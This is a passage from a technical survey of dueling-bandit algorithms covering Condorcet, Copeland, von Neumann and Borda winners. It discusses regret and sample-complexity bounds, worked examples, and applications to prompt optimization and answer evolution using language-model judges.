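where the sum runs over every i other than 1 and the minimum over every j that beats i. This holds for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every matrix with a Condorcet winner. The bound doesn't change if the learner knows that the arms have a total order, so in the long run the early algorithms' strongest assumption gained them nothing.

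Arm 1 is often the opponent that adds the least regret, because its own gap is zero. In that case arm i contributes roughly log T / (4Δ(i)) to the regret. But Komiyama and colleagues give a four-arm example where arm 1 is a poor opponent. Arm 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.6, while arm 2 beats arm 3, arm 3 beats arm 4 and arm 4 beats arm 2, each with probability 0.9. Ruling out arm 2 by dueling it against arm 1 adds about 2.5 log T in regret. Dueling it against arm 4 adds twice as much regret per duel but needs far fewer duels, for a total of about 0.27 log T.

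Their algorithm, Relative Minimum Empirical Divergence (RMED), adds up the evidence against each arm. For every opponent that is level with or ahead of arm i so far, it multiplies the number of duels between them by the estimated divergence D, then sums the results to get I(i). The quantity exp(−I(i)) acts as a likelihood that i is the Condorcet winner, and RMED keeps testing every arm whose likelihood is not yet negligible. The simplest version usually tests an arm against the current favorite. A more complex version estimates which opponent would rule out the arm with the least regret, and it matches the lower bound, including its constant, as T grows. This refinement seems to matter little for search, since always using the winner as the opponent adds less than 1.2% to the regret on average on matrices of 16 rankers.

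These are results about the very long run, and for years there was a gap between them and what anyone could guarantee for a finite number of duels. Take a rival with a gap of 0.01 when the largest gap is 0.4. It contributes about 25 log T to the lower bound if arm 1 is the cheapest opponent, but about 32,000 log T to RUCB's upper bound, even with α close to 1. Saha and Gaillard (2022), in *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, brought the upper bound down to about 400 log T for such a rival. Their regret is at most

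Σ (4 log T + 12) / Δ(i), summing over every i other than 1,

plus smaller terms, which is within a constant factor of the best possible when arm 1 is the cheapest opponent.

The method runs two copies of an algorithm for ordinary bandits, one choosing the left arm of each duel and the other choosing the right arm, and tells each copy whether its arm won. Each copy's rewards depend on the other copy's choices, which change as that copy learns, so the rewards don't come from a fixed distribution even when the preference matrix is fixed. Saha and Gaillard therefore use a bandit algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that also works when an adversary chooses the rewards.

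As a result, the same method works when an adversary picks a new preference matrix in every round. Regret is then the learner's shortfall against the best single arm in hindsight, and its expected value is at most 4√(KT) + 1. With 16 arms and a million duels, that is about 16,000 in total, or 0.016 per duel. The learner doesn't need to know whether the preferences are fixed or changing. Akash and colleagues prove lower bounds of order √(KT) for changing preferences and Σ log T/Δ(i) for fixed ones. They also extend both guarantees to contests between more than two arms.

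### Naming the winner with few duels

In best-arm identification, the learner must name arm 1 with probability at least 1 − δ in as few duels as possible. The number of duels it holds is its *budget*, and regret doesn't matter.

The direct method is to find a promising candidate and check that it beats each rival in turn. Checking rival i takes about log(1/δ)/Δ(i)² duels, so the whole check costs about

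H_cw = log(1/δ) × Σ 1/Δ(i)², summing over every i other than 1.

According to Saad and colleagues, *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (2023) gives an algorithm that achieves a budget of this order with high probability. One close rival can dominate the sum. A rival with a gap of 0.01 contributes 10,000 log(1/δ), as much as 100 rivals with gaps of 0.1 combined.

This number of duels is optimal, up to constant and logarithmic factors, if every other arm loses by its largest margin to arm 1. Strong stochastic transitivity guarantees this condition, but a total order does not. The condition matters because any correct algorithm needs at least about log(1/δ)/g² duels on each inferior arm i, where g is the largest gap by which that arm loses to any other. If its largest loss is to arm 1, then g = Δ(i), and these lower bounds add up to H_cw. Otherwise, fewer duels may be enough.

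### Showing that every other arm loses

The method that needs fewer duels assumes that a Condorcet winner exists. If every arm except one loses to another arm, the remaining arm must be the winner, even if the learner has barely tested it. In Komiyama's four-arm example, checking arm 1 directly takes 300 log(1/δ) duels, while checking that arms 2, 3 and 4 each lose to their strongest opponent takes about 19 log(1/δ). If arm 1 won its duels with probability 0.51 instead of 0.6, the direct check would take 30,000 log(1/δ) duels, and the other check would take the same number as before. This doesn't help with every near-tie. In the four-output example, b loses only to c, so the learner still has to determine which of those two wins.

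*Verification Based Solution for Structured MAB Problems* (Karnin, 2016) turned this idea into a two-phase method. The exploration phase selects a likely winner, with modest confidence, and an opponent for each of the other arms. The verification phase then checks, with error at most δ, that each of those arms loses to its opponent. If the check fails, the method starts again. For very small δ, verification uses almost all of the expected comparisons, so finding the winner takes about as many comparisons as confirming it. The number of comparisons used for exploration does not depend on δ, but it grows at least as fast as K². With many arms and an ordinary error rate such as 5%, exploration can therefore use more comparisons than verification.

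Saad and colleagues (2026) count the duels spent searching for opponents separately from those spent on certification, and find how best to balance the two. Suppose s other arms beat arm i by a gap of at least g. An opponent drawn at random is one of them with probability about s/K, so the learner has to try about K/s opponents, at roughly 1/g² duels each. Certifying the loss then takes log(1/δ)/g² duels. If the learner accepts only the strongest opponent, g is large and certification takes few duels, but s can be as small as 1, which makes the search long. Accepting any of several fairly strong opponents shortens the search but lengthens certification.

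Write s(i) for the number of opponents that the learner would accept for arm i, and g(i) for the smallest gap by which any of them beats it. Each sum and maximum runs over every arm except the winner:

- Search cost = Σ K / (s(i) g(i)²) + log(1/δ) × max K / (s(i) g(i)²)
- Certification cost = log(1/δ) × Σ 1/g(i)²

Saad and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their algorithm's budget is at most of the order of H_cw or the sum of the search and certification terms, whichever is smaller. The bound uses the best choice of every s(i), which the algorithm doesn't have to know. In the four-arm example with arm 1 winning at 0.51 and δ = 0.05, H_cw is about 90,000, while the search and certification terms add up to about 200. These figures indicate only the scale, because the bound leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, one of them raised to the sixth power. With so few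 arms, those factors could easily matter more than the difference between the two formulas.

The algorithm eliminates arms in rounds, giving each surviving arm a score with two parts. For the first part, it searches all K arms for a strong opponent and estimates the gap with fresh duels, counting the result only if the arm loses. This would be enough if arm 1, the Condorcet winner, had no close rivals, but a near-tie can make its estimate slightly negative. The second part therefore measures how the arm does against its harder surviving opponents, using a value between the 1/8 and 1/4 quantiles of its gaps. This value is positive for arm 1, which beats every other arm, and negative for many inferior arms. The algorithm drops the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats until one arm is left. It then stops if the dropped arms scored clearly below zero, or if a direct check shows that the last arm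 beats all the others. If neither holds, it doubles the budget and tries again.

Their lower bound shows that the duels used for search are unavoidable in general. For any algorithm with error at most δ, where δ is at most 1/12, and any preference matrix without ties, there is another matrix with the same winner, the same best values of s(i) and the same gaps g(i) on which, with probability at least δ, the algorithm needs as many duels as search and certification together, up to a factor of log K. In the new matrix, the strong opponents are ones that this particular algorithm is slow to try. The result therefore doesn't rule out that an algorithm could use fewer duels on a given matrix, for example because it happens to try the right opponents early.

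In simulations with 64 arms, the new algorithm used fewer duels than the one that achieves H_cw. Karnin's method was sometimes competitive at that size, but the number of duels it needed grew much faster as the number of arms rose to 900. The preference matrices were artificial, with most pairs of inferior arms exactly tied.

### Average budgets and budgets that rarely overrun

Karnin bounds the expected budget, whereas Saad and colleagues bound the budget that the algorithm exceeds with probability at most δ. A reviewer for NIPS 2016, where Karnin's paper appeared, had already objected that comparing the two kinds of guarantee could be unfair, since earlier results held with high probability and were therefore stronger.

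The difference is real. When K is fixed and δ becomes very small, Karnin's expected budget approaches the number of duels needed for certification with the strongest opponents, and the number needed for the search becomes negligible. The search only has to succeed most of the time, because the method starts again when it fails, and these long runs are too rare to raise the average much. But a budget that holds with probability 1 − δ has to cover all except a fraction δ of the runs, including most of the unlucky ones. The search must then succeed with very high confidence, which explains the term log(1/δ) × max K/(s(i) g(i)²). The extra factor applies only to the search that needs the most duels, because several searches are much less likely to go badly wrong in the same run.

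Saad and colleagues show that the gap between the two guarantees can be as large as a factor of K and that no algorithm can remove it. The expected budget matters most to someone who pays for judge calls over thousands of prompts, while the high-probability budget matters more for a system that must answer each user within a time limit.

### When no arm beats all the others

None of these guarantees hold if there is no Condorcet winner. In the three-output cycle, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each answer has clearly lost to one of the others after enough duels, so RUCB's pool of possible champions is empty. Step 3 then picks a champion at random, and step 4 pits it against the answer that beats it. No answer ever duels itself, and the algorithm never settles. If there is also a terrible fourth answer that loses to the other three, RUCB still picks its champion at random from all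 four, so the terrible answer takes part in about a quarter of the duels for as long as the algorithm runs.

Zoghi and colleagues saw this kind of failure in an experiment with five search rankers, none of which beat all the others. They measured regret by how many other rankers each one beats, and RUCB's regret grew in proportion to the number of duels. Such cases were not rare in their data. With simulated users who browse many results, the chance that a random group of rankers had a Condorcet winner fell quickly as the group grew. If RUCB has a deadline, it returns the arm that has beaten the most others in the duels so far, which is a sensible guess but has no guarantee.

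If no Condorcet winner exists, an identification algorithm that accepts a candidate only after checking that it beats every rival will usually never stop. This wastes duels, but the user can at least see that something is wrong, and a designer can let the algorithm stop and report that there is no Condorcet winner.

Algorithms that rely on the losses of the other arms can fail less visibly. Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016), in *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, call the result of running a Condorcet algorithm without a Condorcet winner "unpredictable" and use the four-arm example again to explain why. The elaborate version of RMED mostly duels arms 2, 3 and 4 against one another, which is enough to show that each of them loses to another arm. It then returns arm 1 as the winner, though it has tested arm 1 much less. Suppose arm 1 lost to each of the others with probability 0.51. Arms 2,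 3 and 4 would still lose heavily within their cycle, and the algorithm could still return arm 1, even though it beats no other arm. To be safe when a Condorcet winner may not exist, an algorithm must also count the losses of the arm it intends to return, as algorithms for Copeland winners do.

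## Finding Copeland and von Neumann winners

When a Condorcet winner may not exist, a learner can look for a Copeland winner, which beats the most other arms, or a von Neumann winner, which is a mixture of arms that no single arm beats. Finding a Copeland winner requires counting the arms' wins and losses with enough confidence. The learner can find a von Neumann winner by running two algorithms against each other and averaging their play.

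### Copeland regret

An arm's Copeland score divided by K − 1 is the share of the other arms that it beats. The *Copeland regret* of a duel is the highest such share minus the average share of the two arms in the duel. In the three-output cycle, every answer beats one of the other two, so no duel adds any regret. In the four-output example, c beats all three others and b beats two of them, so a duel between b and c adds (0 + 1/3)/2 = 0.17. Under the earlier definition, based on the Condorcet winner, the same duel would add only 0.005. Copeland regret ignores margins, so it can be large even when the judge's preference is slight.

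Zoghi and colleagues bound the number of duels that include an arm other than a Copeland winner, so their results also apply to other definitions of regret.

### Copeland Confidence Bound

The SAVAGE algorithm can also find Copeland winners, but it compares every pair about log T times. Zoghi and colleagues' Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) needs far fewer duels when T is large. CCB extends RUCB. A typical round has five steps.

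1. For every pair, compute an optimistic estimate of the preference probability, as in RUCB, and a pessimistic one that subtracts the bonus instead of adding it. The two estimates form an interval around the observed share of wins.
2. For each arm, count the opponents it beats or ties with on the optimistic estimates. This is its optimistic Copeland score. The pessimistic estimates give a pessimistic score in the same way.
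3. Choose a champion at random from the arms with the highest optimistic score, usually favoring a shortlist of likely winners. An arm leaves the shortlist once its optimistic score is below another arm's pessimistic score.
4. Choose as challenger the arm with the highest optimistic chance of beating the champion, skipping any arm that has already clearly beaten it. If no remaining arm is likely enough to win, the champion duels itself.
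5. Hold the duel and update the counts.

Skipping such arms in step 4 lets CCB settle on an arm in cases where RUCB never does. In the three-output cycle, once z has clearly beaten x and x has clearly beaten y, CCB needs no more information about x and can duel it against itself.

CCB also keeps a list of *formidable opponents* for each arm, which are arms that have clearly beaten it before. When an old result becomes uncertain again, as in RUCB, CCB often rechecks the arm against its formidable opponents instead of trying all K − 1 others. The list can be short because, if a Copeland winner loses to L arms, L + 1 clear losses are enough to rule out any other arm. For example, if a fourth answer that loses to x, y and z is added to the cycle, two clear losses rule it out, since x, y and z each lose to only one arm.

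Let C be the number of Copeland winners. For a suitable choice of the bonus, CCB's expected regret is at most of order

(K² + (C + L) K log T) / Δ².

Here Δ is the smallest gap among the duels between Copeland winners and other arms and the L + 1 widest losses of each non-winning arm. Two inferior arms can therefore be almost tied without affecting Δ. On Zoghi and colleagues' search data, replacing Δ with the smallest gap in the whole matrix would raise the bound by a factor of tens of thousands on average. C and L were usually small on those data, and when they are, the bound is of order K² + K log T for fixed gaps.

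The K² term is still a problem when there are many arms. Zoghi and colleagues mention that Bing ran 200 experiments at a time. With 200 arms, K log T overtakes K² only when log T reaches 200, after roughly 10⁸⁷ duels.

### Scalable Copeland Bandits

The other algorithm, Scalable Copeland Bandits (SCB), removes the K² term by turning the task into an ordinary bandit problem. To "pull" arm i, SCB picks a random opponent and repeats the duel until it is clear which arm is better. The reward is 1 if arm i is better and 0 otherwise. An arm's average reward is therefore the share of other arms it beats, and a standard elimination algorithm can find the arm with the highest average. SCB duels that arm against itself for the rest of the phase, then starts again with a much longer phase and a stricter error rate.

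This works because only a few arms can have few losses. Suppose m arms each lose to at most d others. Each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs among them has a loser, and no arm can lose more than d times, so m is at most 2d + 1. Of 500 arms, at most 21 can have ten or fewer losses. Most of the others lose to enough arms that comparing them with a few random opponents reveals their weakness.

SCB's regret is at most of order K(L + log K) log T / Δmin², where Δmin is now the smallest gap between any two arms. With L small and the gaps fixed, the bound is of order K log K log T. The dependence on Δmin is a drawback, because SCB can waste many duels deciding which of two poor, closely matched arms is better. In simulations, CCB had the lowest regret on a problem with five search rankers, but SCB did much better than CCB on an artificial problem with 500 arms.

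### How few duels are enough

Komiyama and colleagues derived a lower bound on Copeland regret in 2016. To be confident that arm i is a Copeland winner, a learner has to rule out every set of reversed results that would put another arm ahead of it. For each such set, the sum over its pairs of the number of duels times the pair's divergence D from a fair coin must reach about log T. The lower bound is the smallest regret of any schedule of duels that meets all these conditions for at least one Copeland winner.

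Suppose that the terrible fourth answer in the earlier cycle example loses each duel with probability 0.9. Duels among x, y and z add no regret, so the learner can hold any number of them. To confirm that x is a Copeland winner, it must also check that x beats the fourth answer. This takes about 2.7 log T duels with a regret of 1/3 each, for a total of about 0.9 log T. The learner never has to test y or z against the fourth answer, because it needs to find only one Copeland winner.

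Komiyama and colleagues' algorithm CW-RMED matches the lower bound as T grows, including the constant, provided the lowest-regret schedule is unique. But it has to solve an optimization problem whose number of constraints grows exponentially with K, so they also give a simplified version, ECW-RMED, which finds its schedule by little more than sorting. On random sets of 16 search rankers, the average constant in front of log T was 670 for the lower bound, 730 for ECW-RMED and 880,000 for CCB's guarantee. In practice, CCB's regret on sets of 16 rankers without a Condorcet winner was only a little more than three times that of ECW-RMED, so most of the difference between their constants comes from CCB's bound being loose.

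Best-arm identification can require many more duels without a Condorcet winner. In *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023) prove that if every gap is above Δ, any algorithm with error at most δ needs on the order of K² log(1/δ)/Δ² duels in the worst case. Checking a Condorcet winner against each rival takes only about K log(1/δ)/Δ² duels. The worst case occurs when the Copeland winner beats only about half the other arms. L then grows in proportion to K, so CCB's regret bound also becomes quadratic in K. If the preferences are transitive, a version of Bengs and colleagues' algorithm needs only about K log K duels for fixed gaps and error rate.

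Bengs and colleagues also let the judge declare a tie, and give each arm half a point if a tie is the most likely result. The guarantees for CCB, SCB and CW-RMED assume that no two arms are exactly tied. An algorithm that duels two copies of an answer until one is clearly better could use its entire budget on them, so merging copies first is safer.

### Double Thompson Sampling

CCB uses the most favorable values that fit the data. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, instead draws random values that fit the data and treats them as true. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) adapts it to duels. For each pair, the algorithm keeps a *Beta posterior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of P(i,j). It starts uniform between 0 and 1 and narrows around the observed share of wins as results come in. Each round goes as follows.

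1. Compute the optimistic Copeland scores, as in CCB, and keep only the arms with the highest score.
2. Draw one value of P(i,j) for every pair from its posterior. Among the remaining arms, pick the one that beats the most others according to these values, breaking ties at random. This is the first arm of the duel.
3. Draw fresh values for the first arm's matchups. Ignore any arm that has already clearly beaten it, and pick the one with the highest drawn chance of winning. The first arm itself takes part with a fixed value of 1/2, so it becomes its own opponent if no other draw is higher.
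4. Hold the duel and update the posterior for that pair.

If an arm has won 3 of 10 duels against a rival, the posterior draw puts it ahead about 11% of the time. After 30 wins in 100, this happens less than once in 30,000 draws. The algorithm therefore keeps exploring pairs that are still uncertain and soon stops exploring the others.

The elimination in step 1 guards against repeatedly choosing an arm that beats most others but loses to the Condorcet winner. Wu and Liu describe a Condorcet winner that beats every other arm with probability 0.501, and a second arm that loses to it but always beats the rest. This is close to the four-output example, with c as the narrow winner and b as the second arm. Early on, c's draws fall on either side of 1/2, so c rarely appears to beat every other arm, while b reliably appears to beat every arm except c. The algorithm could therefore keep choosing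 b as its first arm for a long time if step 1 didn't eliminate b once enough duels had shown that it loses to c. Wu and Liu add in a footnote that a Borda winner may be more appropriate in this case, which would make b the right choice.

They prove a regret of order K² log T in general, assuming no exact ties, and improve this to K log T + K² log log T for Condorcet problems and most practical Copeland problems. The improvement comes from looking only at the roughly K log T rounds in which a given inferior arm i is the first arm. Choosing an opponent for i is like an ordinary bandit problem played over those rounds, so most opponents appear only about log(K log T) times each.

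The algorithm breaks ties at random in step 2, so it spreads its duels over all the Copeland winners, and its regret bound grows with their number. A variant called D-TS+ breaks ties by estimated regret instead. On five search rankers with no Condorcet winner, its regret was less than a tenth of CCB's and lower than ECW-RMED's. Its regret also varied much less than ECW-RMED's, which had a standard deviation almost twice its mean because some preference probabilities were close to 1/2.

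### Duels between prompts

Two recent systems use Double Thompson Sampling with language models as judges, but they look for different kinds of winner. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses it to choose a prompt, the instruction that tells a model how to do a task. Each arm is a prompt. In a duel, a model answers the same question under two prompts and a judge picks the better answer, so nobody has to supply correct answers. From time to time, the optimizer has a model write variations on the leading prompt, adds them to the pool and removes weak prompts.

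Wu and colleagues tested the optimizer on 16 reasoning tasks from BIG-bench Hard, with Llama-3.3-70B as both the judge and the answering model. Among methods that don't use labels, it found the most accurate prompt on 13 tasks, starting from 20 prompts per task. Its prompt reached 94.2% accuracy on one logic task, compared with 86.1% for the next best method, but on several tasks its lead was about one percentage point or less, well within the variation between runs.

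Another experiment compared learning algorithms on four kinds of question from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries with reference answers. A model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On questions asking for a description, Double Thompson Sampling reached 4.61 after 15 rounds, compared with 4.55 for RUCB and 4.48 for random duels. The differences are small, and RUCB did worse than random duels on questions about entities.

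The quality of the judge mattered more. On a geometry task, when two prompts led to different answers, Llama picked the correct one only 59% of the time. The leading prompt stayed around sixth to eighth place out of 20 in true accuracy, however many rounds the optimizer ran. More duels can remove random noise but can't correct a judge that consistently picks wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Sonnet picked correctly 87% of the time, and using it as the judge led to better prompts.

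The optimizer returns the prompt with the highest Copeland score in its pool, so the result depends on the pool, which changes as the optimizer adds variations on the leader. A prompt that beats the leader may gain an extra win from each variation, as with the copies of z earlier. Wu and colleagues suggest that with few duels and a noisy judge, the best prompt is closer to the one that wins most often overall. This describes the Borda winner, which their algorithm doesn't aim to find.

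### Breeding better answers

*Duel-Evolve* (Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to answers to a single question. One language model both writes and judges the answers. The main change is that a single Bradley-Terry model replaces the separate posteriors for each pair. It uses all the duels to estimate each answer's hidden score and the uncertainty in that estimate. This makes sense when new answers keep arriving. A pool of 200 answers has 19,900 pairs, most of which will never duel, but under Bradley-Terry the learner can use a new answer's duels with a few familiar ones to estimate how it compares with the rest.

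Each generation has three phases:

- **Update:** fit the scores to all duels so far.
- **Evaluate:** draw a random score for each answer from its estimated distribution, and hold duels between the answers with the highest draws. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the result counts only if the two verdicts agree.
- **Evolve:** pick promising answers as "parents", using random draws again but also including some recent answers, and show them to the model with their estimated scores. The model then writes new answers that try to improve on them.

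At the end, the system returns the answer with the highest estimated score. On 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems from MathBench, a small model, Gemma-3-4b, went from 57% to 90% accuracy in the first ten generations of 12 answers each. It reached 94% after 150 generations, at least 20 percentage points above the best alternative. On 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a larger Gemma model solved 37.4% after 200 generations, over 12 points more than the other methods that refine answers repeatedly. For the programming problems, all these methods also received feedback from a few public test cases, so the judge's preferences weren't the only signal.

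Duel-Evolve looks for the answer with the highest hidden score. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, that answer is the Condorcet, Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winner. If it doesn't, the result depends on which duels the algorithm runs. In the three-output cycle, if every pair duels equally often, the fitted scores put the Borda winner x first, whereas the Copeland scores are tied. In the four-output example, equal numbers of duels put b first. But Duel-Evolve concentrates its duels on the leading answers, and if almost all the duels are between b and c, the fitted scores put c first. Duel-Evolve is therefore closer to seeking a weighted Borda winner, with opponents drawn mostly from the strongest answers found so far.

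Karlekar and colleagues warn that their method amplifies any bias in the judge, such as a preference for confident answers over correct ones. The risk is greater than when choosing from a fixed list, because the new answers in each generation are based on those the judge favored.

### The preference matrix as a game

For von Neumann winners, the learner can use the game between a player and an adversary directly. Two players each choose an arm without seeing the other's choice, and the arms duel. The winner gains one point and the loser loses one. The row player's expected payoff is 2P(i,j) − 1, which is zero for an even match. In the three-output cycle, the payoffs are:

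| Row player's arm | Against x | Against y | Against z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| y | −0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| z | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |

The game is *zero-sum*, since one player's gain is the other's loss, and it is the same game from either side. A von Neumann winner guarantees an average payoff of at least zero. A learner that doesn't know the matrix can have two *no-regret* algorithms play the game against each other, an approach called "sparring". Over many rounds, a no-regret algorithm does nearly as well on average as the best single arm would have done against the same sequence of opponents. A typical one shifts probability toward arms that have earned high payoffs so far. The method for changing preferences described earlier also uses sparring.

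To see why it works, suppose the two algorithms, Left and Right, each end up with a win rate at most g below that of the best single arm in hindsight.

1. Right's average play is a mixture of arms, and it ties with itself. So at least one arm in that mixture would have won at least half the time against it.
2. Left did at most g worse than that arm, so Left won at least 1/2 − g of the duels. Right therefore won at most 1/2 + g.
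3. No single arm would have done more than g better than Right did. So every arm would have won at most 1/2 + 2g of its duels against Left's play.
4. Left's average play therefore wins at least 1/2 − 2g of the time against every arm. As g shrinks toward zero, this becomes the definition of a von Neumann winner.

The argument applies to the average over all rounds, and the strategy in the last round may be far from a von Neumann winner. In the cycle, if Right mostly plays x, Left gains by moving toward z. Right then does better with y, after which Left does better with x, and so on. The two can keep switching in this way while their averages approach the weights 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. To use the result, the learner picks a past round at random and draws an arm from Left's mixture in that round. Some methods for training language models by self-play are based on the same game.

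### Learning from context

Dudík and colleagues used sparring for *contextual* dueling bandits, in which the learner sees a context, such as a user's query, before each duel, and preferences depend on that context. The learner now seeks a good policy, a rule that maps each context to an action. In a duel between two policies, each chooses an action for the same randomly drawn context, and the two actions are compared. These duels define a huge preference matrix with a row for every policy. Its von Neumann winner is a mixture of policies that wins at least half the time, averaged over contexts, against any policy in the collection.

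Their first algorithm runs two copies of Exp4.P, an existing no-regret algorithm for contextual bandits, against each other. With K actions and M policies, its regret over T rounds is at most of order √(KT log(M/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret here is based on the average payoff that the best policy in hindsight would have earned against the two actions played in each round. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the contexts and preferences. For random contexts, running the algorithm for m rounds gives a mixture of policies whose payoff against any policy is at least −ε, where ε is of order √(K log(M/δ)/m).

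The guarantee for finding an approximate von Neumann winner doesn't depend on the gaps between arms. Without contexts, each arm counts as a policy, and the search takes on the order of K log(K/δ)/ε² duels even if some arms are exactly tied. The learner never has to determine which of two nearly tied arms is better, because either answer is good enough for an approximate solution, whereas the exact Copeland winner may depend on which one is better.

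Exp4.P is hard to run with many policies because it needs time and memory proportional to their number. A policy with 100 yes-or-no settings, for example, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions. The number of duels remains manageable because the natural logarithm of 2¹⁰⁰ is only about 69.

Dudík and colleagues' other two algorithms avoid listing the policies. They first run duels between random pairs of actions and record the results. They also need a *classification oracle*, a program that takes the loss of each action in each recorded context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. An ordinary machine-learning classifier can approximate this oracle. In one algorithm, SparringFPL, both players repeatedly call the oracle to find the best policy against the other's past play, with random noise added. SparringFPL then returns an equal mixture of the policies that one player chose.

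Both algorithms need on the order of K² log(M/δ)/ε² recorded duels. SparringFPL makes about K⁶ log(M/δ)/ε⁴ calls to the oracle, and ProjectedGD makes about K⁸/ε⁴. With 10 actions and ε = 0.1, which guarantees winning at least 45% of duels against any policy, K⁶/ε⁴ is already 10 billion, before the logarithm and constants. The regret is also higher, growing as T^(2/3) instead of √T, because the learner explores at random before using what it has found. These are worst-case bounds, and an approximate answer may need far fewer calls, but meeting the guarantees takes too many calls to be practical with more than a few actions.

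## Finding a Borda winner

An arm's Borda score is its average win rate against the other arms, which a learner can estimate by sampling duels. This makes the Borda winner the simplest of the four winners to find. The learner only has to assume that no two arms tie for the top score. But many of the sampled duels are against weak arms, and these add a lot of regret.

### The Borda reduction

The algorithm "pulls" arm i by dueling it once against an opponent chosen uniformly at random from the other K − 1 arms. The reward is 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses, so the expected reward is the arm's Borda score, B(i).

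Jamieson and colleagues call this the *Borda reduction*. It turns the dueling bandit into an ordinary bandit in which each arm's average reward is its Borda score, so one duel per opponent is enough. Scalable Copeland Bandits also uses random opponents, but it repeats each duel until one arm is clearly better, because it counts how many opponents each arm beats.

Any algorithm that finds the best arm of an ordinary bandit now finds the Borda winner. A simple one is *successive elimination*, which pulls all remaining arms equally often, keeps a confidence interval around each average, and drops an arm once its interval lies entirely below another arm's. Dropped arms must still serve as opponents for the remaining arms. In the four-output example, where c narrowly beats every other output and b beats d and e by a wide margin, the learner soon drops d and e. If it also stopped using them as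 opponents, b and c could only duel each other, and c would eventually win.

Let G(i) be the Borda gap of arm i, meaning the best Borda score minus B(i). The reduction finds the winner with error at most δ in about

log(1/δ) × Σ 1/G(i)², summing over every i other than the Borda winner,

duels, up to constants and a factor that grows extremely slowly as the gaps shrink. If the gaps stay fixed, this is proportional to the number of arms. In 2015 the best bounds for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least as K², and Jamieson and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer Borda. That argument is weaker now that the cost H_cw of checking a Condorcet winner is also a sum over K − 1 rivals.

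They also prove that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions. Take an inferior arm i and raise its chances against every arm except the current winner by a little more than G(i). Arm i is now the Borda winner, while the old winner's score is unchanged. A correct algorithm has to return different arms for the two matrices, but only duels that involve i can tell them apart, and those probabilities differ by only about G(i). The algorithm therefore needs on the order of log(1/δ)/G(i)² duels with arm i. Adding this up over all inferior arms gives an expected total of at least

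(1/90) × log(1/(2δ)) × Σ 1/G(i)².

The theorem applies only when there are at least four arms, the error rate is at most 0.15, and the matrix entries lie between 3/8 and 5/8. It doesn't cover the four-output example, because b always beats d and e there.

### Comparing the costs

In the four-output example, finding the Condorcet winner means separating c from b in their direct duel, where the gap is 0.01. That takes on the order of 1/0.01² = 10,000 duels, before constants and logarithms. The Borda winner is b, and the Borda gaps of c, d and e are 0.32, 0.50 and 0.50. Their sum of inverse squares is

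1/0.32² + 1/0.50² + 1/0.50² ≈ 9.8 + 4 + 4 ≈ 18.

Including the constants narrows the difference only slightly. By Hoeffding's inequality, 30 duels per answer against random opponents, or 120 in all, are enough to rank b first with probability at least 95%. By the same inequality, deciding whether b or c is better with that confidence takes about 15,000 duels between them.

The Borda procedure returns b and the Condorcet procedure returns c, so this saving doesn't help someone who thinks c is the right answer.

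Finding the Borda winner doesn't always take fewer duels. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, two good and 14 terrible. Good answer g beats good answer h with probability 0.6, both always beat the terrible ones, and the terrible ones tie with each other. Then g is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Checking g against each rival takes about 1/0.1² + 14/0.5² = 156 duels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. But the Borda scores of g and h are 0.973 and 0.960, a gap of only 0.013, so the Borda reduction takes about 5,700 duels, ignoring the same factors. An algorithm that uses the low variance of win rates close to 1 would need perhaps a tenth of that, which is still more than the direct check. The reduction is slow here because only one in 15 of g's duels is against h, and the rest can't distinguish the two.

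### Using only the informative opponents

Jamieson and colleagues designed an algorithm for this kind of problem, called Successive Elimination with Comparison Sparsity (SECS). It starts from the fact that the difference between two Borda scores is a sum over opponents:

(K − 1)(B(i) − B(j)) = 2(P(i,j) − 1/2) + Σ (P(i,m) − P(j,m)), summing over every m other than i and j.

If a few terms account for nearly all of this sum, the learner can ignore the others. In the 16-answer example, the direct duel between g and h supplies the entire difference. The user chooses a number k of opponents to look at, and SECS repeats three steps:

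1. Pick one arm at random from all K arms and duel it against every remaining candidate.
2. For each pair of candidates, find the k opponents against which their estimated win rates differ most. Add up those k differences and the term for the direct duel to get a *partial gap*.
3. Drop a candidate if its partial gap to another candidate is clearly negative, or if the ordinary estimates of their Borda scores already separate them.

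A rough calculation shows where the saving comes from. After t duels per candidate, each pair has met about t/K times, so each estimated win rate is off by about √(K/t). A partial gap adds up about k + 1 such terms and is off by at most about (k + 1)√(K/t), whereas the error in the full sum is about K/√t. The learner is looking for a difference of about K × G(i) in either case. It needs about 1/G(i)² duels to see this in the full sum, but only about

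(k + 1)² / (K × G(i)²)

to see it in the partial gap. For the 16 answers, k = 0 is enough, and this part of the cost falls by a factor of 16. In the four-output example, even k = 1 gives (1 + 1)²/4 = 1, so there is no saving. Jamieson and colleagues recommend k = 5 for typical problems, and at that value the bound improves on the Borda reduction only with more than 36 arms.

The guarantee requires that, for each arm with a small Borda gap, the k largest differences that SECS leaves out add up to at most a third of the partial gap in the winner's favor. If an arm does much better than the Borda winner against a few opponents and slightly worse against all the others, SECS can drop the Borda winner.

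Tests of SECS used two collections of web search data from Microsoft, MSLR-WEB10k and MQ2008-list. Each arm ranked documents by a single feature, with 136 features in MSLR-WEB10k and 46 in MQ2008-list. In each duel, two features ordered the same random pair of documents, and the feature that agreed with human relevance labels won. With small values of k, SECS needed as few as half as many duels as the Borda reduction, and it returned the right arm in every run.

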